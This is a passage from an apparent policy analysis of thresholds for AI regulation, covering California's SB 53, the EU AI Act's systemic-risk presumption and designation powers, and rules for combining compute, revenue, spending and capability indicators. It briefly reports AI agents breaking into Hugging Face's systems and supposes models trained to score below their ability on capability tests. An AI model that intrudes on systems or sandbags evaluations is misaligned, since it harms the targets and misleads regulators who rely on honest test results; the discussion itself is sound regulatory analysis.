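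A research-spending test might not catch either laboratory. Thinking Machines would have had to spend half of its 2025 funding round in a single year to reach $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger catches a laboratory without a product only if the laboratory spends on the scale of the largest companies.

Research spending is also difficult to measure. When Epoch AI compared research compute with the cost of final training runs, two of the three companies it studied, MiniMax and Z.ai, had not published accounts for all of 2025. Epoch AI therefore used Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 and MiniMax's from October 2024 to September 2025. It matched this spending to models released a quarter later, because companies pay for research before they release the result. A legal test would need a single accounting year and a rule for the delay between spending and release.

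### When the owner's income decides

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so the income from rocket launches and satellite internet counts toward its revenue. This puts xAI far above $500 million whatever Grok earns. The inclusion looks right on the frontier yardstick, since Grok 4.6 scores 156.2, but the test reaches the right answer for a reason that has nothing to do with Grok.

The purchase may not have changed xAI's legal position. California also counts companies that share a controlling owner as affiliates, and Elon Musk controlled SpaceX before the purchase. If he also controlled xAI, SpaceX was already its affiliate.

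DeepSeek could be in a similar position. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. If he controls both, the fund's fees count toward DeepSeek's revenue. If DeepSeek had also trained a model above 10^26, a good year on the Chinese stock market could then move it into the heavier class without any change in its models or customers.

### A back-test on Anthropic

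SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Had it applied a year earlier, Anthropic's duties in 2025 would have depended on its 2024 revenue. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025, which at first sight is twice the threshold.

But annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue extrapolated over a year, as Epoch AI explains, and a fast-growing company earns much less over the preceding twelve months. If the annualised rate grew steadily by a factor of g during 2024 and ended at R, revenue for the year was

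revenue = R × (1 − 1/g) ÷ ln(g)

If R is $1 billion, revenue for the year is $607 million with threefold growth, $497 million with fivefold growth and $391 million with tenfold growth. Anthropic would therefore have exceeded $500 million only if growth had been less than about fivefold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described tenfold growth that year, from about $100 million to $1 billion. Anthropic would probably have failed the test, though the result could change if growth was uneven or the reported rates were inaccurate. Epoch cautions that individual figures like these are not completely reliable.

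This would have been a serious error on the frontier yardstick. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.8, less than one point below the best model of the time. In May it released Opus 4, which may have exceeded 10^26 operations. Yet Anthropic would have had at most the basic duties for the whole year, with no obligation to publish a safety plan. OpenAI would have easily met the revenue test, because its annualised revenue was $5 billion at the start of 2025.

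The misclassification would have ended after a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $5 billion by July 2025, so its 2025 total put it above the threshold from January 2026. The lower threshold of $100 million that Senator Wiener proposed in July 2025 would have covered Anthropic a year earlier at any of the growth rates above.

A $1 billion research trigger might also have covered Anthropic sooner. Epoch reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and that this spending has grown about fourfold a year. If growth in 2024 matched that trend, Anthropic spent roughly $1.7 billion on compute that year. If at least 58% of that went to research, the company would have passed the trigger in 2024 even before counting staff costs.

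### How long before others catch up

How much these omissions matter depends partly on how far behind the omitted developers are. Many of them release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight ECI points. At the recent pace, eight points would take about seven months rather than four, so four to seven months is a reasonable range for the lag in general capability. Moonshot's K3, for example, reached 157.3 in July 2026, about four months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level.

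The real gap may be wider, because Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found a large difference on a test that rewards factual knowledge and penalises invented answers. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored −10, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 6, while three leading closed models scored between 20 and 33. Invented answers would probably make a model less useful to an amateur who could not recognise a wrong instruction.

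By July, however, Moonshot, Meta, Z.ai and xAI were all within ten points of first place on Artificial Analysis's general index (2026). Points on that index are not comparable with points on Epoch's ECI, but Z.ai looks closer to the frontier there than on the ECI.

Cyber capability has been tested more directly:

| Source | Open-weight model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Four to seven months behind the closed frontier |
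| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Probably the best open-weight model at release, but significantly behind the strongest closed US models |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months behind the closed frontier |

The finding from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is compatible with AISI's because the closed models from April were so much better than their predecessors that a lag of a few months could mean a large difference in ability. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models and concludes that it has narrowed. Epoch's October estimate makes that conclusion less certain, although it uses different tests.

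If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one should match the cyber skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026. That projection assumes steady progress, but the April models made an unusual jump.

A lag this long makes it tolerable for a law meant to give governments early warning to miss some developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which will usually reach a dangerous capability first, are probably covered. AISI and CAISI could also test GLM-5.2 without a reporting law, because it is an open-weight model that anyone can download. Governments would mainly lose information about the model before its release.

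The same omission is serious for a law meant to keep a capability away from careless or malicious users. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards, because nobody controls access. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies. Four to seven months is less time than California needs for its yearly review of the definitions, let alone for a new statute.

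Defenders of open models dispute how harmful this is. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent many more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are plausible. Delangue's example shows that open models can help a technically skilled company, but the hospital is a better guide to how quickly most organisations can respond.

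Covering Z.ai under SB 53 would not by itself settle this dispute, because the act does not forbid releasing a risky model. The state would get an account of the tests Z.ai ran, and Z.ai might face some pressure to run more.

### Outside the definition, or out of reach

In April 2026, the ten best open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index all came from laboratories based in China. The thresholds explain only some of the duties that these laboratories do not perform, because two separate obstacles are involved.

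Based on its estimated compute, DeepSeek was outside California's definition up to V3.2. It would have had no obligations under the act for those models even if it had moved its offices to San Francisco, so only a different test could have included it.

If Moonshot instead used 2 × 10^26 operations to train K3, it would be a frontier developer, because California's definition covers anyone who has trained such a model and makes no exception for foreign companies. Enforcement would be difficult because California would have to establish its authority over the company, obtain records held in China and, if Moonshot had enough revenue for the penalty clause to apply, collect the fine. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not make any of these steps easier.

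A capability threshold might bring DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai within the law on paper, but its practical effect would depend on whether they had offices, customers or assets that a regulator could reach. Open weights make enforcement harder, because an American company can download a model and run it without a contract with the developer. New York's law probably does not cover that company either, so people in New York could have access to a powerful model for which nobody within the state's reach owed any safety duty.

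Some omissions depend on how a model is released rather than on size or location. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly does not yet cover open-source ones. An open-weight model from an American developer could therefore miss that review even if it exceeded every threshold in the table and its developer was willing to cooperate.

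## How does the EU AI Act combine a compute threshold with other criteria?

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training run used more than 10^25 operations. A provider, the Act's term for a company that places a model on the EU market, can argue that its model is above the threshold but poses no such risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the model's abilities and its number of users. These provisions can correct both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, but each correction needs a Commission decision, and the Commission's pages on these rules report no such decisions.

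### The presumption and how to contest it

The Act targets "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act as amended to 27 July 2026, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model meets the first criterion if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

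On a plain reading, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also qualify through its measured capabilities, without a Commission decision. But Article 51 specifies no benchmark or passing score, so a developer below that threshold cannot tell whether its model qualifies, and companies can reliably apply only the compute part of the test themselves.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The study of compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues proposes starting the two weeks when a company commits resources to pre-training. Under that proposal, a company that reserves enough chips in March for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would have to notify in March, even if the run didn't pass 10^25 until June.

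When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists benchmark results and scaling laws among the evidence a provider can submit. The provider must keep meeting the systemic-risk obligations while the Commission considers the argument, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change materially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

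Mistral could plausibly make such an argument for Mistral Large 2, which is above the threshold but scored about 21 points below GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company could say that a model so far behind lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission could reply that the argument is not exceptional, because leading models gain about 14 points a year and nearly every covered model would therefore be 21 points behind within about 18 months.

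Successfully rebutting a systemic-risk classification would save a provider a lot of work. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to respect copyright and summarise its training data, and most must also supply technical documentation. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Classification adds the most obligations for developers of open-source models, because they are otherwise exempt from much of the documentation.

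### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the examples in *Recital 111*, a European Commission page that reproduces part of the Act's preamble, and the capability evaluations mentioned in a Commission question-and-answer page. The two criteria on reach appear in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

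| Criterion | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Quality or size of the training data | The model |
| Types of input and output, such as text or images | The model |
| Results of capability evaluations | The model |
| Level of autonomy and scalability | The model |
| Tools the model can use | The model and the software around it |
| Impact on the EU market due to reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | Reach |
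| Number of registered end-users | Reach |

Several of these criteria cover things that training compute doesn't measure. Connecting a model to a web browser and a programming environment adds nothing to its training compute, but the Commission can take those tools into account. It can also consider a distilled model's test results without working out how much of the teacher model's compute to count.

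Reaching 10,000 business users creates a presumption only about a model's reach, and the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model. The number of business users is also a rough measure of how many people a model affects. A model that 12,000 small shops register to use for stock-keeping passes the threshold, but a model with 20 business customers does not, even if those customers offer it to 30 million people. The separate end-user criterion could correct this, but only if the provider can count people who use the model through another company's product.

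It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Annex XIII refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the preamble treats reach as an alternative to capability. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the provider of a popular but mediocre chatbot could argue that its model cannot, by definition, pose systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to take reach into account. A preamble helps to interpret a law's articles but cannot override them, so a designation that relied on both reach and capability would be easier to defend.

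A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has detailed new reasons. At the recent pace of progress, a model that matched the leading models at designation would be about seven points behind them by then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

### What counts as training compute

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines specify which compute counts towards the 10^25 total. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, as described earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute, the total excludes failed experiments, evaluations and the training of auxiliary models, which help to train another model, for example by scoring its answers during reinforcement learning.

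Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private training data and 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Its countable total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If it also used 3 × 10^24 on failed experiments and 5 × 10^23 on a scoring model, neither amount would count. These exclusions keep the total closer to the compute that shaped the finished model, but leave out much of the research effort behind it.

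The guidelines also set a much lower threshold for being a general-purpose model at all. A model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Specialised models, such as those that only transcribe speech or forecast the weather, do not qualify even above 10^23.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modifier can use up to 10^25 without becoming a provider. If it uses more, it takes on every systemic-risk duty, including notification. For a model without systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, such as the new data it used.

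The Future of Life Institute's overview also gives fixed figures: a third of 10^23 operations for ordinary models and a third of 10^25 for systemic-risk models. These make most sense as a fallback for a company that cannot find out how much compute the original model took. If the original took 2 × 10^26 operations, the relative rule allows 6.7 × 10^25 of further training, while the fixed figure allows only 3.3 × 10^24. A developer that keeps its compute secret could therefore change the legal position of everyone who modifies its model.

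The one-third rule has the same weakness as the main threshold, because it uses compute to judge how much a model has changed. DeepSeek turned its base model into R1-Zero, a far better mathematical reasoner, with about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. If another company had done this to DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed below one-third and would not have become a provider, even though it, rather than DeepSeek, had made the change.

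### Three studies of possible tests

In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre announced six studies on how to classify general-purpose models. Fifteen outside experts had worked with the Centre between September 2024 and June 2025. The studies informed the guidelines, but they are external work and do not represent Commission policy. Three of them are directly relevant to the systemic-risk test.

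Erben and colleagues compare ways to measure, report and check training compute and to update the threshold. A regulator can calculate the total from the hardware used or from the model's size and data. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 1.2 × 10^25 operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that should take about 8.3 million chip-hours. If the developer's records showed 12 million, the hardware-based total would be 1.7 × 10^25, and the regulator could ask about the discrepancy. The study suggests this kind of cross-check for declared runs, and whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters for undeclared ones.

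Erben and colleagues recommend setting the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly so that it continues to do so. They think tracking a particular level of capability would become harder as methods improve. Targeting the top models implies a rising threshold, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 but 24 above 10^26. It also fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares models with the most advanced ones. But a dangerous model would drop out of the top 20 without becoming safer, so the Commission would need another ground for keeping it covered.

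The study relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies, because most developers of reasoning models had not published how they divided their compute. It also states that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, which is a good argument for frequent reviews.

*A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, another study in the Joint Research Centre collection, addresses classification by measured capability. The benchmark route in Article 51 currently specifies no scores, and a workable method would supply them. It would have to specify which tests to use and how close to the leading model a model must score. As the comparison of developers showed, a one-point change in that margin can decide whether a company is covered. Benchmarks also need a working model, so they cannot replace compute for a notification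 that is due before training ends.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They compare ways to count these people through chat products and through programming interfaces, which let other companies' software send requests to a model, and they also consider public data and surveys. Under their proposal, providers above certain thresholds would report monthly user numbers to the regulator, which would weigh them alongside other evidence.

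Röttger and colleagues count users because small effects on many people can add up to a large harm, whereas the usual worry is about weapons and cyberattacks. A chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias may have little effect on any one person but a large effect on society if millions of people consult it, even if the model isn't advanced. The researchers accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they consider its harms almost certain to be happening already.

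Reach is therefore a poor substitute for compute if the aim is to find models that could help someone build a weapon. An obscure model might be more dangerous than a popular one, and one malicious user would be enough. Reach suits a law that also addresses bias and misinformation. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and society, while California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. The same study leaves out another kind of reach, use in critical settings such as hospitals or power grids, where a model with few users could still cause serious harm.

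### The dispute over 10^25

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new legislative proposal. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but does not specify whether the threshold should then fall, to keep covering the same capability, or rise, to stay near the largest training runs.

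*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

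In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an internal Commission document listing the year's priorities. The Commission had tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the compute threshold for 2026, but was unlikely to specify the wider designation criteria further that year (coverage summarised in the law firm newsletter Simmons & Simmons' *AI View*, 2026). By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

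The order of these priorities matters because a higher threshold makes designation more important. The table applies the current threshold and a possible threshold of 10^26 to four models, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training compute | Epoch Capabilities Index | Presumption at 10^25? | Presumption at 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | About 129 | Yes | No |
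| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | No | No |

Raising the threshold would spare Mistral Large 2, which seems sensible, but it would also remove the presumption from GPT-5, one of the strongest models of 2025. To keep GPT-5 covered, the Commission would have to rely on the model's measured capabilities or designate it, and either route would require criteria that the Commission had postponed developing further. It can already apply the criteria in Annex XIII, but without guidance on how much weight each one carries, providers cannot predict its decisions and have more room to challenge them.

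### The position in December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations. The amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. In late November, the Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave the same figure and showed no delegated act changing it.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's pages on the two articles and on enforcement do not contain this list, and they mention no model designated below the threshold and no successful rebuttal. A rebuttal might have succeeded privately, since Article 52 does not require the Commission to announce its answers to individual companies.

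One reason may be that the Commission's enforcement powers are new. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to models, require safety measures, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as its preferred first step, with formal powers in reserve. Most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary code of practice, so the Commission may be getting much of what it wants from them without formal decisions.

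In late August the Commission sent companies, including some in China, requests for information about safety and security. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has a capable model below 10^25 FLOP. Such requests could still help the Commission find one, and it can also draw on the scientific panel of 60 experts.

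### A test that depends on its regulator

Unless the Commission acts, the EU's combined test works almost exactly like a compute test, covering models above 10^25 and leaving out those below it. A provider that wants its model removed has to assemble the evidence itself and has a financial reason to do so. To add a model below the threshold, however, Commission staff or the panel's experts must notice it, test it and justify a decision that the provider may contest. Over-inclusion is therefore likely to get more attention than under-inclusion, even if officials consider both equally important.

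Staff time could sharply limit the number of designations. If each decision took three officials four months, for example, ten decisions would take ten person-years. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, also handles the notifications and safety reports for models above the threshold. The July 2026 amendments require the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but they set no budget or number of posts. They also make it responsible for supervising many AI systems built on their provider's own models, and AI systems built into very large online platforms.

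The lack of visible designations is weak evidence against the Act's design, because the Commission has had its full powers for only four months. It is better evidence that the Commission's flexible power to designate models does not quickly correct a fixed threshold. By December 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 had been out for a year and Kimi K2.5 for about eleven months, and both developers had since overtaken them with newer models. Designating either model now would be too late to affect its release.

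The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold can influence developers even before the Commission uses it. Keeping training compute just below 10^25 does not guarantee an exemption, which weakens the incentive to aim for 9.9 × 10^24. California's law has no such deterrent, since its regulators cannot designate a model below the threshold. But the deterrent depends on developers believing that the Commission might act. Publishing even a few decisions would make that more credible and show developers how the Commission weighs the criteria. Deadlines for answering rebuttals and responding to the panel's alerts would make it harder for either correction to lapse through delay.

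## Does combining several indicators correct the errors?

Combining indicators usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. It reduces under-inclusion only if the indicators miss different developers, and compute, revenue and research spending often miss the same ones because all three measure scale. A capability test is more likely to find a small, efficient laboratory, but it can give developers a reason not to test their models.

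Legislators can combine indicators in three ways. An "and" rule covers a developer only if it exceeds every threshold, as California's does for large frontier developers. An "or" rule covers a developer if it exceeds any threshold. A scoring rule covers a developer if the weighted sum of its indicators exceeds a cut-off.

### The arithmetic of "and" and "or"

Suppose two tests each miss 20% of the developers that a law should cover and wrongly catch 10% of the others. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one test doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

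An "and" rule, which covers developers that exceed both thresholds, covers 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the developers the law should cover and misses the other 36%. It wrongly covers 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the remaining developers. An "or" rule, which covers developers that exceed at least one threshold, misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the developers the law should cover, but wrongly covers 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the rest.

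In an invented industry with 25 developers that the law should cover and 200 that it should not, the results are:

| Rule | Right developers missed | Other developers wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 5 | 20 |
| Both tests, joined by "and" | 9 | 2 |
| Both tests, joined by "or" | 1 | 38 |

Switching from an "and" rule to an "or" rule correctly includes eight more developers but wrongly includes 36 more, which is 4.5 unnecessary inclusions for each omission corrected. Legislators should choose "or" if they think one omission is worse than 4.5 unnecessary inclusions, and "and" otherwise. That judgment depends on the duties imposed. A registration form costs a harmless company very little, which favours "or", while a yearly audit costs enough to favour "and".

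California's law roughly follows this logic, since it uses compute alone for the basic duties and adds revenue for the heavier ones. But at the error rates above, more than a third of the developers that should publish a safety plan would still not have to.

### When both tests miss the same laboratory

The errors of real tests are rarely independent. Efficient training lowers both a laboratory's compute total and its training cost. If the laboratory is also small, it probably has little revenue and a modest research budget.

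If both tests in the example miss the same five developers, combining them with "or" misses those five too, so it doesn't reduce the number missed. It may also wrongly catch more developers, because the tests can still make different mistakes about the others. If those mistakes are independent, "or" wrongly catches 38 developers instead of the 20 that either test wrongly catches alone.

Most real cases fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. If each test misses a share m of the right developers and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

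m² + r·m·(1 − m)

With m = 20% and r = 0.5, 12% of developers escape both tests, so combining the tests with "or" misses three of the 25 developers rather than one. Nobody has measured r for AI developers. But training cost and compute rank models in nearly the same order at any given time, so r is close to 1 for those two tests, and adding a training-cost test to a compute test with "or" would achieve little.

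### What California's experts advised

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), the final advice of Newsom's expert panel, divides the possible thresholds into four types, with precedents from other fields.

| Type | Example for AI | Precedent | When a developer can know the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Employees or revenue | US workplace-safety rules exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from some injury records | Before training |
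| Cost | Training compute or its price | US clean-air permits apply from 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

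Their main advice is to choose the type of threshold that matches the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups can use revenue or headcount, while one meant to prevent misuse should use a measure of what models can do. If the worry is disruption from widespread use, the number and type of users matter more.

Legislators then have to check whether the indicator is practical. A developer that learns only after release that it has passed a threshold cannot change how it handled its training data. Outsiders should also be able to check the result. Bommasani and colleagues warn that many companies may not comply if each decides for itself whether a law applies to it, and they cite an earlier AI law in New York as an example.

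Bommasani and colleagues do not recommend a particular combination. They advise against using compute alone, and against generic company measures that ignore how the AI industry works. They consider capability tests and observed impact promising but not ready, because it is unclear which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the indicators as well as update the threshold values. The draft drew more than 60 responses. Respondents disagreed about whether compute thresholds are worth having, but all who commented on them accepted that they have significant flaws.

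The panel's suggestion to use compute as a first filter amounts to an "and" rule. If a regulator examines only models above the compute threshold, a model faces further duties only if it exceeds the threshold and also looks risky on examination. The examination can exempt harmless models, but if the filter misses 20% of dangerous models, even a perfect examination won't catch them. The threshold therefore needs to be low. DeepSeek's V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at about 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations, would have been examined under a threshold of 10^24 but not under the EU's 10^25.

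### Anthropic's two proposals

Three weeks after the panel's report, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a disclosure law for the largest developers. It calls for a combination of thresholds for computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. The only figures it gives are examples from internal discussions: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Anthropic asked start-ups to comment on the thresholds and recommended reviewing them periodically.

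The wording doesn't make clear whether the "or" describes one test with two halves or two options for legislators. If it is one test, the spending half would cover well-funded laboratories that have no product, which a revenue test misses. Including capital spending also helps with the accounting problem of a trigger based only on research spending, because chip purchases would count in full in the year of purchase. A laboratory that rents its chips has little capital spending, but its rent for research computing would presumably count as research spending.

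Senator Wiener added a revenue test to SB 53 that month. It used the same $100 million figure but had no spending alternative, and developers had to meet both the revenue and compute tests.

By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had set out a more precise test in a framework written mainly for the US federal government. It covers a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the revenue test excludes income from other businesses.

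Four invented developers show how this differs from California's test for the heavier duties.

| Developer | California | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run 3 × 10^25 operations; no revenue; $1.5 billion on research | No | Yes |
| Largest run 5 × 10^25; $2 billion in AI revenue | No | Yes |
| Largest run 2 × 10^26; $600 million in revenue, $100 million of it from AI; $300 million on research | Yes | No |
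| Largest run 8 × 10^24; $50 million in AI revenue; $200 million on research; a leading model | No | No |

Both rules miss the last developer, the frugal laboratory. Adding the spending alternative does not help, because the laboratory operates on too small a scale to meet the compute test or either money test. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. It expects that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

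The 2026 framework also imposes much heavier duties than the 2025 proposal, including outside evaluation and perhaps a way for government to block unsafe models, which makes it easier to justify covering only developers that meet all the thresholds. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because, although both versions would cover it, it already follows many of the practices it wants the law to require, so the new burden would fall partly on its rivals.

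### Adding indicators into a score

The usual model for combining indicators into a score comes from banking. *Global systemically important banks*, from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, explains how the committee identifies banks whose failure could damage the world economy. Supervisors score each bank in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, connections to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, and complexity. Each score is the bank's share of the total for a large sample of banks, in hundredths of a per cent, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. A bank whose average score is above the cut-off of 130 must hold extra capital, and the amount rises with the score. Supervisors can use their judgement to add a bank below the cut-off or change a result, but only in exceptional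 cases and with documented evidence. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* contains 29 banks.

A legislature could score AI developers in a similar way. In this invented example, it scores each indicator from 0 to 1, gives each a weight of 25% and sets the cut-off at 0.50.

| Indicator | Frugal laboratory | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.10 | 0.60 |
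| Revenue | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Users | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Capability | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Score | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The score covers the large company, whose model is mediocre, and leaves out the laboratory with the most capable model. Even a perfect 1.00 for capability would raise the laboratory's total only to 0.29, because three of the four indicators measure scale and together outweigh capability.

Changing the weights helps only if the change is drastic. If the other three indicators share the remaining weight equally, capability must carry about 50% of the total for the laboratory to reach the cut-off, and about 54% for it to outrank the large company. At those weights, the score mostly measures capability but still requires data on the other three indicators.

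Bank supervisors had a related problem when the category for services that are hard to replace counted for more than they intended, so they capped it at 500 points. In a 2019 example, the Basel Committee gives an imaginary bank 2,000 points for the assets it holds for customers, which brings the category average to about 837. The cap reduces that average to 500 and lowers the bank's final score from about 350 to 283. A similar cap of 0.50 on revenue would lower the large AI company's score to 0.50, but it would not raise the frugal laboratory's score, since a cap can only reduce a score.

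Adding up scores across categories makes more sense for banks than for AI models, because each category describes a way a bank's failure would spread damage. A bank that is large, complex and closely connected to others would do more damage by failing than one that is only large. A model that can help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous because its developer has few customers. A combined score would better suit a law concerned with bias or misinformation.

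### A capability override

The law can keep the combined score and add an override that covers the frugal laboratory. In the example, it could cover any developer that scores at least 0.50 overall or at least 0.90 on capability. It would then cover the laboratory, which scores 0.95 on capability, and still cover the large company, whose overall score meets the 0.50 threshold.

An override of this kind corrects only under-inclusion. To exempt the large company as well, the law would have to cover only developers that reach a minimum capability, such as 0.50. But that minimum would also exempt a rich company that was about to catch up, as Meta did between 2025 and 2026.

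If dangerous capabilities trigger the law, the main drawback is that developers will have a reason not to look for them or disclose what they find, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. This would be especially harmful because the public learns most of what it knows about models from their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, when some of the risks may first appear. They would cautiously consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

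Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year and a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that testing will reveal a dangerous ability. If the duties apply only when testing reveals one, testing adds an expected $1.5 million a year in compliance costs, and not testing adds nothing. If the law instead treats an untested model as dangerous, not testing costs the full $5 million, so the developer can expect to save money by testing as long as the tests cost less than $3.5 million a year.

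Such a presumption would need a low compute minimum, perhaps 10^24 operations, so that hobbyists did not have to prove their models harmless. A developer could still test carelessly or train a model to score below its ability, so someone else should run the tests that decide the outcome. Government institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's help, but they need access to closed ones.

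### The combinations applied to real developers

Of the thirteen developers compared earlier, seven were close to the frontier on Epoch's general index on 1 September 2026, and Z.ai belongs with them because of its model's cyber skills. The table applies four rules to all thirteen. The override covers any developer with a model that a government institute finds about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at narrow cyber tasks.

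| Developer | Should the law cover it? | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue | Anthropic's 2026 test | California's "and", plus the cyber override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Yes | Very probably | Probably |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Very probably | Unknown |
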